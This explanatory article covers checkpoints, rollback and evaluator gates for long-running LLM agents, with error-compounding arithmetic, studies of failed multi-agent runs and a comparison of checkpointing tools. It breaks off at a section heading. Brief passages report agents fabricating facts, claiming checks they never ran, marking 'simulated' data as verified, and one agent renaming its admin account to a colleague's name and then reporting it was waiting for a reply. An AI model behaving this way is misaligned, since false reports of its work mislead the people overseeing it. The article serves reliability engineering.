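# Checkpoints and evaluator gates: stopping faulty AI agent work before later steps build on it

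## How one mistake spreads through an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. People use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse data, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. Each step builds on what earlier steps produced, such as a file, a number or a note about what a web page contained, so an early mistake can affect every later step. To contain such mistakes, software around the agent saves the state of the work at chosen points (checkpoints), and a separate evaluator can reject a piece of work before any later step depends on it (evaluator gates).

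*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went wrong in this way. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking for Alex Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Checking the recipient right after the message went out would have revealed the error about 80 turns earlier.

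### The loop and its origin

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, separates the agent from its harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores state and handles retries. The harness follows fixed rules, so if its code will not start step five until step four has passed a check, nothing the model writes can change that. Asking the model in the prompt to check step four doesn't guarantee that the check happens. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. Where one component judges another's output, the worker is the agent being judged.

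The loop starts when the harness saves a checkpoint, a copy of the state of the work from which a run can resume. After the worker does a piece of work, an evaluator (a program, test suite, model or person) compares the result with the acceptance criteria, the written conditions that the work has to meet. If the work meets them, the harness saves the new state as an accepted checkpoint and the run continues. If it does not, the harness can perform a rollback, which returns the work to an earlier checkpoint and discards what came after. A gate is a point that the harness won't let work pass until the evaluator accepts it. A gate can make two kinds of error, false acceptance, when it passes wrong work, and false rejection, when it refuses correct work.

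Saving checkpoints alone protects against crashes and lost time, but not against wrong results, which are saved along with the right ones. Rolling back to a checkpoint also doesn't undo external effects, which are changes outside the state that the harness can restore. In the chat example, the account would still have its new name after the agent was returned to its first step.

Brian Randell, a computer scientist at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, described the same loop in 1975 in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* and called it the recovery block. On entering the block, the program saves its state. It runs a primary routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program discards the saved state and moves on. If it fails, the program restores the saved state, runs an alternate routine that a programmer has written to do the same job in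 another way, and applies the same test. If no alternate passes, the block fails, and the larger block around it restores its own saved state and tries its own alternate.

Randell was concerned with design faults, which make the alternate essential because a faulty routine will usually repeat its error on the same data. An agent that tries again after a rejection is often the same model with nearly the same input. Its output varies, so a second attempt may succeed, but nobody has designed that attempt to fail differently from the first. Wang and colleagues also point out that a conventional integrity check confirms that a stored item is intact, while an item in an agent's memory can be intact and still false, since its truth depends on where it came from and what it means. Acceptance testing is therefore harder for an agent than it was for Randell's programs.

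### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and nothing repairs an error. The probability that all n steps succeed is then (1 − e)^n. An agent that gets 95.1% of its steps right (e = 0.049) would complete about 45% of its 16-step tasks without a mistake, since 0.951^16 ≈ 0.45.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps after which the chance of success falls to a given level s. If p is the accuracy of one step, that number is ln(s)/ln(p). At p = 0.951, the chance of success falls to one half after about 14 steps. Halving the error rate from 0.049 to 0.0245 doubles that length to about 28 steps and raises the chance of success on the sixteen-step task to 67%.

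A gate raises the chance of success because the worker redoes a failed piece of work before later steps build on it. If the sixteen steps are split into four pieces of four, each piece succeeds with probability 0.951^4, or about 82%. If a perfect evaluator checks each piece and the worker gets one independent retry, the chance per piece rises to about 97%. The chance that all four pieces are correct is then about 87%, compared with 45% without gates. Real evaluators make mistakes, and a model's second attempt is seldom independent of its first, so 87% is an upper estimate for this example.

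As Sinha and colleagues state, the formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Chen and colleagues, after surveying 1,547 papers, treat independent compounding as a useful null model and say that no one has confirmed it as a law. Some real runs do better than the formula predicts, and others do worse.

Error rates differ between steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard 128-bit fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. If every call had the same independent 1% chance of error, about 14% of runs would succeed. With one provider, the model got the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that produced any, which on the same assumption would mean an error rate of about 0.25% per call. That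 estimate understates the model's failures because it leaves out 71 further sessions with the same provider that produced no fingerprint. Some of those were abandoned development runs, but others had looped or stopped early. Counting all of these sessions, the success rate is 20%. The errors also clustered. Seven long runs skipped the same rounds, 40 to 47 of 64, and none of the successful runs did.

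The kind of operation matters as well. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and separately scored how well it kept a running count and how well it recognized repeated records. The count was right at all 8,000 steps. Recognition errors rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the ledger to 0.011 in the second, partly because a record could repeat one from much earlier only late in the ledger. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the count failed in all 20 runs.

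Two theoretical papers draw opposite conclusions from such variation. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate rises linearly with the number of steps already taken, which makes long tasks somewhat harder than (1 − e)^n predicts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors concentrate at a few key decisions. If k of n positions are key, the chance of a correct result is roughly (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the error rate at key positions and e_non is the tiny error rate at the rest. This chance declines much more gently when k grows more slowly than n. Their argument concerns tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and they call it a synthesis that they have not fitted to data. If something similar holds for agent steps, a gate after a key decision is more useful than several gates elsewhere.

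Agents can recover from some errors. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer (2026)* tested Qwen3.8-27B on tasks of sixteen steps. When the model was given a full description of the state, only 68% of its actions were legal, and all 20 runs contained at least one invalid call, but 16 runs still succeeded. If every step had to be right the first time, 68% accuracy per step would lead to success in only about one run in 500. The test allowed twice as many actions as the task needed, so the model could try again, and software can detect an invalid call at once, which it can't do for a valid call with a wrong number in it.

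Repair is less common on more realistic tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. Recovery depended in large part on feedback from the environment. Coding agents seldom caught their own mistakes but often recovered because the environment returned detailed feedback. Agents operating a computer more often detected the mistake but stayed stuck for lack of such feedback.

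The independence assumption fails here as well. In the same runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. This is a correlation, and difficult stretches of a task would produce some of it even if one error had no effect on the next. Testing whether mistakes cause further mistakes requires inserting them into the record and observing what the model does.

### What past mistakes do to the next step

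Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred five-letter words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Most models in the first group tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of that group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

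The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers called this effect self-conditioning and found that making models larger did not remove it.

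One attempted remedy, telling the model to recheck its total at each turn, gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Another remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, helped considerably. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total, but an agent that needs a decision from fifty steps back cannot drop earlier turns so easily.

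Thinking mode alone removed the effect. Qwen3 models in that mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those answers.

Experiments from 2026 put limits on that result. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that reason before answering. They put one or two wrong solutions to a problem into the prompt and told the model to check each before solving the problem afresh. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20% on the mathematics tests. On a set of hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 41%. Telling the open-weight models outright that the solution was wrong did not fully restore their scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on competition mathematics, lost little. On problems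 from the 2025 AIME, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%, and on some other sets there was no loss.

Other models wrote most of the wrong drafts, so this experiment concerns mistakes in the context generally, whoever made them. The results probably differ from those of the adding task because of what the model had to read. Cheng's prompt directed the model to the faulty draft, while the Qwen3 models in the adding task worked without going back to their old answers. Agents usually have to work from earlier output, as in Cheng's experiment, since a step that edits a file starts from the file's current contents.

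Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *Pigeonholing*. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked the same question again. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The test sets were small, with 43 problems in spatial reasoning and 50 in coding, and the model had already failed each coding problem once. When the researchers repeated the mistake five times instead of once, in tests on small open-weight models, performance dropped by at least a further 14%.

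The effect thus persists in 2026 models, though its size ranges from almost nothing to very large depending on the model and task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model in these two sets of experiments, so results for the strongest models of late 2026 could differ.

A mistake can also spread even if the model makes no new ones. In a follow-up to his ledger experiment, Serval altered one entry in the model's history so that the record count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number. When he placed a line with the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. The software that supplied this line had access to the correct answer, which a real harness seldom has. Serval also repeated the line at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether one correction would be enough. It does show why a value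 from an accepted checkpoint is worth putting back into the model's input.

In longer tasks, a good share of failures come from earlier errors that carry into later steps. *LongDS-Bench (2026)*, a test of long data analyses, classifies between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures as errors specific to long tasks. The largest group of these errors is cascades, in which a wrong intermediate state carries over into later turns.

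### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such errors spread. They studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks, and 7 from a second collection of agent logs. For each run, they asked where the error entered, what carried it forward, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and which kind of control could have caught it.

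Separate instances of Anthropic's Claude each annotated one run using a written protocol of 38 fields, and Wang and colleagues have no human annotations of the same fields for comparison. The nearest outside check is the "decisive" step that people had already marked in every Who&When run. Across 88 runs, the step Claude marked as the mistake's origin matched the decisive step in 40, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. The two were at most one step apart in 52 runs. An earlier origin is not necessarily an annotation error, because the plan often contained a wrong assumption before the decisive step acted on it. The sample was also not random, since the researchers prepared 203 runs and annotated 96 of them in batches before their budget ran out. One of the 96 turned out to have a correct answer, which leaves 95.

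In the Who&When runs, errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of another 67% of the run later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's understanding of the task, meaning its plan, its list of facts or its assumption about what a page had shown. Of the original errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had never obtained, claimed a check it had never done, or passed a placeholder such as a dummy access key to a tool that then reported success.

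In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of those runs (88%). In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some response, usually a new plan or a retry, followed in 34 runs. None of the responses fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem.

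Every run in the sample failed, so the sample excludes any run in which an agent read the evidence in time and recovered. The protocol also follows the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, which all but rules out a fault that some response had fully removed. The absence of successful repairs is therefore largely a result of how the runs and faults were selected. The 34 responses are useful for studying how repairs go wrong, but of little use for estimating how often they do.

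The harness can also add errors. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and in 25 of those 26 the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This count comes from a text search of the raw logs, not from Claude's annotations. A gate that accepts anything in the answer field would have passed those answers on to be judged as the agents' work.

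For each run, the annotator also listed the controls that would have both observed the error and reached the faulty state, then picked the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking assumptions against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
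| Rules for stalling and stopping | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

Wang and colleagues tested none of these controls. The table shows a model's judgement, made after the runs, of what evidence would have been available to each control. A judge that had the contradicting evidence might still have overlooked it, as the agents did in 60 runs. To learn how many failures a judge would prevent, someone would have to rerun the same tasks with the judge in place.

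The study lists checkpoint-and-restore as a control that would have observed and reached the error in only one run. It separately records 35 runs that could have been saved by rolling back only the agent to the moment before the error. The counts probably differ because a checkpoint can't detect an error and can undo one only after something else has found it and identified a point before it. In 56 other runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again. For those runs, the evaluator would have had to judge the plan itself before the harness saved it as accepted.

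## Choosing what to save and how often

A rollback helps only if the harness has kept a copy of the work from before the error. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the symptom typically appeared long after the error, so a harness that saves at regular intervals would have saved work containing the error many times by then.

### Crashes and wrong results

Most checkpoint software is designed for recovering from crashes. A crash is immediately obvious, and the state saved just before it is normally sound, so the harness can resume from the latest copy. But if an agent makes a mistake that goes unnoticed, the latest copy will contain that mistake.

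Supercomputers have the same problem when a hardware fault corrupts a number without stopping the program. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues analysed two remedies in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013). One is to keep several old checkpoints, so that at least one probably predates the error. The other is to run a check immediately before a save. If the check catches every error, the saved copy is correct, and the program never has to go back further than the last checked copy.

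Each checkpoint of an agent's work needs a status. It is saved when the copy is complete but no evaluator has judged it, accepted once it passes its gate, and rejected if it fails. The harness may keep a rejected checkpoint for diagnosis but must never resume from it. After a crash, the harness can continue an unfinished piece of work from the latest saved checkpoint, because that piece still has to pass its gate. The next piece of work may start only from an accepted checkpoint.

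The number of copies worth keeping depends on how long errors stay hidden. Aupy and colleagues modelled a ten-day computation with an error every 8.76 hours on average, a mean delay of about 17.5 minutes before detection, and room for three checkpoints. When a save took ten minutes, the most efficient interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk that an error would outlast all three copies was 1 in 2,617. Faster storage that cut each save to one minute shortened the most efficient interval to under 35 minutes, so three copies covered less than two hours of work instead of five, and the risk rose to one half. With unlimited storage, the delay before detection has almost no effect on the most efficient interval. Slow detection is a reason to keep more copies, or to space a fixed number of copies further apart.

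Agent software can run into the same limit. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. If a run of 100 turns changed files in one directory at every turn, only the copies from the last 20 turns would remain. An error with the median delay that Wang and colleagues found would be 67 turns old when its symptom appeared. A harness can avoid this by exempting accepted checkpoints from automatic deletion until the run ends.

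### What a checkpoint must hold

Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the cleaned files and records a pass. If the harness then restores the files from before the cleaning but keeps the agent's later memory, the agent may release the infected repository as verified, because its memory still contains a pass that was valid only for the cleaned files. A checkpoint therefore has to save everything that later work relies on, all from the same moment.

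| Contents | What can go wrong without them |
|---|---|
| Files and environment | The agent's memory describes files that are no longer there |
| Plan | The agent repeats finished work or changes course |
| Conversation, or a summary plus the full log | The agent loses earlier decisions and the reasons for them |
| Facts, each with its source | Nobody can tell which facts came from rejected work |
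| Acceptance criteria, with a version number | The evaluator judges the work by the wrong conditions |
| Verdicts, each tied to the version judged | A pass carries over to work that no evaluator has seen |
| Log of external effects | The agent makes the same payment twice |

The conversation is the hardest part to save compactly. A long run outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so many harnesses replace older messages with a summary. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs every event outside both the harness and the environment where the agent runs programs. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also use the log to retrieve details that a summary left out.

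When an evaluator rejects a result, saved sources help the harness find other work with the same error. Suppose an agent took an exchange rate from a page that turned out to be five years old and used it in three tables. If each stored number links to its source, the harness can find all three tables. Without those links, it has to discard all work done since the agent read the page or risk keeping a wrong table.

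A verdict should identify the exact version of the files it applies to, for instance by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the files change. The evaluator reaches its verdict after the checkpoint is saved, so the verdict belongs in a separate record that lists the checkpoint, its hash, the version of the criteria and the result. The harness must not roll this record back along with the files, because it would then lose track of later attempts that failed.

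Lessons from a failed attempt should be kept for the same reason. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files together each time the model is about to make a decision. When the agent goes back, the harness restores both from the chosen point and adds the agent's note on what it tried and which assumptions proved false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise separates the state that belongs to one attempt from knowledge that later attempts can use. Such notes should be used with care, because the agent wrote them just after going wrong.

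The log of external effects records what the harness cannot restore. The system in *Planarian* (2026) also records a compensating action for each change to a remote service, and it can run that action during a rollback.

### What current systems restore

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, including agents that run for hours or days. According to its manual page *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect can save the agent's messages, the event history and chosen directories inside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs programs. By default, it saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens. When someone retries a crashed run, Inspect restores the latest complete checkpoint.

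By default, Inspect only gives a warning when a save fails and continues the run, though the user can set it to stop after a single failure. Inspect also can't restore some copies. If the agent creates certain special files in a saved directory, such as a named pipe (a channel between two programs), Inspect stops with an error when it tries to resume. A harness that builds a gate on Inspect should therefore try restoring a copy before marking it as accepted.

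AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives more general advice in *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*. It tells developers to save at natural boundaries in the work, to make every step safe to repeat before adding checkpoints, and to delete checkpoints after a set time or when the work finishes successfully. The AWS advice and Inspect's manual both deal with interruptions. Neither includes an accepted or rejected status, so developers who want one have to add it.

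LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, represents an agent's work as a graph of operations such as model calls and tool calls. Wu and colleagues report that it saves the messages, intermediate results and pending operations after each round. It does not save the files that the agent edited. It can resume from any earlier round, but then reruns all later operations, including the model calls. The table compares LangGraph with Inspect, AgentRewind and the four other systems that Wu and colleagues examined in detail.

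| System | When it saves | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Every 500,000 tokens by default | Messages, event history, chosen directories | Running programs, other files |
| LangGraph | After each round of operations | Messages, results, pending operations | Files, running programs |
| CrewAI | After each completed task by default | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | Files, running programs |
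| Hermes | Before file changes and known destructive commands, once enabled | Project files, latest conversation turn | Earlier conversation, running programs |
| Cline | After file changes and terminal commands | Project files, task history, or both | Running programs, files elsewhere |
| E2B | When the developer's code requests it | Sandbox files, memory and running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |
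| AgentRewind | At every model decision | Agent context and workspace files | Running programs, files elsewhere |

None of the seven undoes external effects. Several also make it easy to combine states from different moments. Cline, for example, lets the user restore the files but keep the current task history, the combination that causes the failure in the malware example. A harness built on LangGraph has to save the files itself and store an identifier for that copy in the graph's state, so that the files and state are always restored together.

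### Where to save and where to check

Saving a checkpoint usually takes much less work than evaluating the agent's output, so the two don't need the same schedule. Inspect's default method stores only the data that changed since the previous checkpoint, whereas an evaluator may have to run a test suite or read a long record.

Saving at every step lets the harness return to the moment just before an error, but most of these saves capture unfinished work, such as a half-edited function or a half-filled table, which an evaluator can't judge well. Saving at a fixed interval, such as every three turns or every 15 minutes, limits how much work a crash can destroy, but it can also capture work partway through. Inspect's timed saves also wait for the current turn to finish, so a ten-minute tool call can delay the next save by up to ten minutes.

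The best place for a gate is a handover, the point where one piece of work is finished and another is about to use it. The result is complete enough to compare with written criteria, and nothing depends on it yet. A reasonable default is to save at every step and check at every handover.

The first thing handed over is usually the plan. Of the 95 errors that Wang and colleagues traced, 13 arose while the system was setting up the task and 24 while an agent was choosing or revising a plan or an action. A harness that checks only finished files can accept good work on the wrong task.

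When a gate rejects a piece of work, the evaluator can search the copies saved within it for the last good one, either by testing from the newest backwards or by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Aupy and colleagues calculated when extra unchecked saves are worth the time they take. When a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, the best schedule had one check for every three saves. When a save took 60 seconds and a check took 300, it had one check for every two. They found little benefit in longer gaps between checks, because every unchecked copy needs its own check during a rollback. With agent work, a further difficulty is that a saved copy may fail the criteria simply because it is unfinished.

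### When several agents exchange results

Rollback becomes harder when agents pass results to each other. Suppose agents A and B start at 9:00 and each saves on its own schedule.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | A saves |
| 9:20 | A sends B a first result |
| 9:30 | B saves |
| 9:40 | B sends A a reply |
| 9:50 | A saves |
| 10:00 | A sends B a second result |
| 10:10 | B saves |
| 10:20 | An evaluator rejects A's latest work |

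The harness returns A to 9:50. This removes A's second result, which B's copy from 10:10 relies on, so B has to go back to 9:30. That removes B's reply of 9:40, which A's copy from 9:50 contains, so A has to go back to 9:10. This also removes A's first result, so B returns to the start. After a single rejection, B has lost all of its work and A has lost all but the first ten minutes. Computer scientists call this the domino effect.

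The cause is a mismatch between copies. A set of checkpoints is consistent if every message in a recipient's copy is also recorded as sent in the sender's copy. No pair of copies from 9:10 onwards meets this condition. Coordinated checkpoints prevent the problem. The harness stops assigning new work, waits until each agent finishes its step and every message arrives, and then saves all the agents and their shared files as one set. A later rollback restores the whole set and does not need to go further back. Aupy and colleagues call such a set a consistent recovery line.

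The drawbacks are that all agents wait for the slowest one, and that a rollback also discards correct work by agents that made no mistake. A gate on each message can reduce this lost work. If an evaluator had accepted A's second result before B received it, and the harness had stored that result, B could keep working from it after A rolled back. The harness would then have to put the stored result back into A's record. Letting A produce it again is risky because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model that repeats a request may generate different content.

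### The cost of checking every k steps

If handovers are far apart, or the work has no natural divisions, the builder has to choose how often to check. Frequent checks add overhead but limit how much work the agent has to repeat. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive the interval that best balances the two for a simple case.

As before, each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability e. After every k steps, a perfect evaluator checks them. If it finds an error, the agent goes back to the last accepted checkpoint and repeats all k steps. Each check takes as much work as c steps.

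One attempt at a segment costs k + c. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. The task has n/k segments, which gives the expected total cost:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k)

For the sixteen-step task with e = 0.049 from the previous section, the costs are as follows.

| Steps between checks (k) | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 4 steps | Check costs 16 steps |
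|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

If each check takes as much work as four steps, checking after every step takes the equivalent of about 84 steps, 67 of them for the checks. A single check at the end takes about 45, because the agent needs 2.2 attempts at the whole task on average. Checking every eight steps takes the least work of the three, about 36 steps. Without any check, the task would take 16 steps but succeed only 45% of the time.

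To find the minimum, take the logarithm of T(k) and set its derivative to zero. With β = −ln(1 − e), this gives k² + ck = c/β, and therefore

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

In the example, k* is 7.1. Checking every eight steps is still better than every seven, because seven doesn't divide sixteen and the two leftover steps would need their own check.

When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the simpler formula k ≈ √(c/e) is close enough. The work per step is then roughly 1 + c/k + ek, where c/k is each step's share of a check and ek is the work the agent can expect to repeat. The sum of these last two terms is smallest when they are equal. The example gives √(4/0.049), or about 9, and checking after the ninth and sixteenth steps would take only slightly more work than checking every eight. Because of the square root, a check that takes four times as much work only doubles the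 best interval.

J. W. Young introduced the square-root rule in 1974 for programs that might crash. His interval is √(2Cμ), where C is the time needed to save and μ is the average time between failures. The factor of 2 arises because a crash stops the program at once and so destroys half an interval's work on average. A wrong step stays hidden until the next check, so the agent has to repeat the whole segment and the factor of 2 disappears.

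### The tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of sixteen calculations, in each of which it multiplied a number by one constant, added a second and kept the last sixteen digits. The researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9% per step, then set their forecasts before running new chains. They expected 44.8% of the chains without checks to end correctly, and 51 of 100 did.

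They then checked each segment with a program that made no errors, and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps. They forecast 1.222 attempts per four-step segment and measured 1.208. For a single sixteen-step segment, they forecast 2.230 and measured 2.083. In all three cases, the interval forecast to need the fewest total steps, including checks, also needed the fewest when measured. That interval was 4 steps when a check counted as 1 step, 8 when it counted as 4, and 16 when it counted as 16. The last match is weak evidence because the formula's totals for 8-step and 16-step intervals are within 1% of each other in that case.

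A second test compared rollback with other methods, including no checks, repeated sampling and a check after each step. Each check counted as 0.874 steps, a figure the researchers had measured from the model's own yes-or-no checks. Using a rule fixed in advance, they chose rollback with a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this method failed once and used the fewest steps, counting checks, of any method that met the target of at most 10% failures. Its average matched the forecast of 25.2 steps.

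These results support the arithmetic under favourable conditions. The checking program could compute the right answer directly by combining the constants of a whole segment into one multiplication and one addition. Few agent tasks allow this shortcut. Even in these simple chains, the error rate varied sharply from one state to another, contrary to the assumption that errors are equally likely and independent.

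### When the formula misleads

Zhao and colleagues prove that T(k) can still bound the expected cost when error rates differ between steps. If the chance of error at each step stays between two limits, including after a rollback, the expected cost stays between the values of T(k) for those limits. When the rate is uncertain, a shorter interval between checks is usually safer. For example, in a sixteen-step task where a check costs as much as four steps, a 10% error rate gives an expected cost of 108 with a single check at the end and 49 with a check every four steps. At a 2% error rate, the single check is better, but by a much smaller margin, 28 compared with 35.

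The condition about rollbacks is hard to meet because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. A segment that fails every time would be retried forever, so the harness needs a limit on attempts, which the formula doesn't supply.

The work a check takes may also grow with the length of the segment, as it does when a model reads everything the agent did. If that work is proportional to k, waiting saves no checking work and only adds repeated work, so the best interval is one step. Many real checks take a fixed amount of work plus an amount that grows with k. If a check takes as much work as four steps, plus half a step for each step it covers, the best interval in the example falls from 7.1 to 6.1 steps.

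The formula also assumes that the check is perfect and that the harness can undo everything in a segment. A real gate sometimes passes wrong work, and the next segment then builds on it. The harness can't undo a payment or a sent message, so each needs a check immediately before it, whatever interval the formula gives.

A quick, imperfect check can still be useful between checks that take more work. Zhao and colleagues consider a task of 1,020 steps with an error rate of 5% and a perfect segment check that takes as much work as two steps. Running this check about every five steps brings the total work to the equivalent of 1.81 steps per step of the task. They then add a quick check after every step, which takes a fifth of a step's work, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The perfect check is then needed only every 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41.

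## Building a gate that can refuse work

The formulas for how often to check assume an evaluator that recognizes wrong work and a harness that acts on the verdict, and the builder has to supply both. For example, an agent might compare what ten cities spent on public libraries in 2025. It looks up each city's library spending and population, fills in a spreadsheet that calculates spending per resident, and writes a two-page report. A gate follows each of these three stages.

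### What makes a check a gate

A gate needs a separate evaluator and a harness that enforces the evaluator's verdict. An agent that rereads its own spreadsheet and finds nothing wrong has not passed a gate, because no separate evaluator checked the work. If a second model finds an error and the harness only adds that model's comment to the agent's input, there is still no gate, because the harness doesn't enforce the verdict. In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published an agent harness that had neither a separate evaluator nor an enforced verdict. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the harness's documentation says that the worker declares its own work complete and no independent evaluator confirms it.

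*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions. It borrows from the V-model of software engineering, which pairs each design stage with a test of the same scope.

| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | A component other than the one that produced the work gives the verdict | An agent approving its own work |
| Authority | The harness enforces the verdict | Criticism that the agent can ignore |
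| Pairing | Each evaluator judges one level: a single step, the way the steps fit together, or the final answer | A rejection that doesn't show which stage to redo |
| Bounded termination | Each level allows a limited number of rejections, after which the run stops and names the level that failed | Endless retries, or a poor answer when the attempts run out |

Externality alone is a weak condition, because a new call to the same model with a restricted input satisfies it. Afoud and Wu prefer a separate model, which is less likely to share the worker's blind spots. Pairing limits how much work is lost when the gate rejects something. In the library example, the agent returns to the spreadsheet to fix a wrong formula and keeps the accepted figures.

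Afoud and Wu's pilot study tested a reduced version, with checks on single steps and on the final answer but none on how the steps fit together. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, worked on five questions from the MuSiQue test, each requiring a chain of four lookups. The study compared five versions of the agent in 47 runs. Two versions had no checks, and none of their 20 runs produced an answer. Each run reached a twelve-step limit or, with the limit removed, continued until the model provider refused further requests. A version with fixed checks, written in ordinary code, answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Its second pass through the questions repeated the first exactly, so the result amounts to four correct answers on five questions.

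Adding a planner to the same checks reduced the score to one correct run in ten. Splitting a question into four subtasks left about three steps for each, and a wrong answer to one subtask carried over into the rest. No evaluator compared the subtasks with each other.

The pilot measured an improvement only in how runs ended, and it can't show how much of that came from checking. The versions with checks also had loop controls, and one that intercepted repeated actions might have prevented the endless loops on its own. No run in any version gave a wrong answer, so the pilot also doesn't show whether the checks would have stopped one.

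### Write the criteria before the work starts

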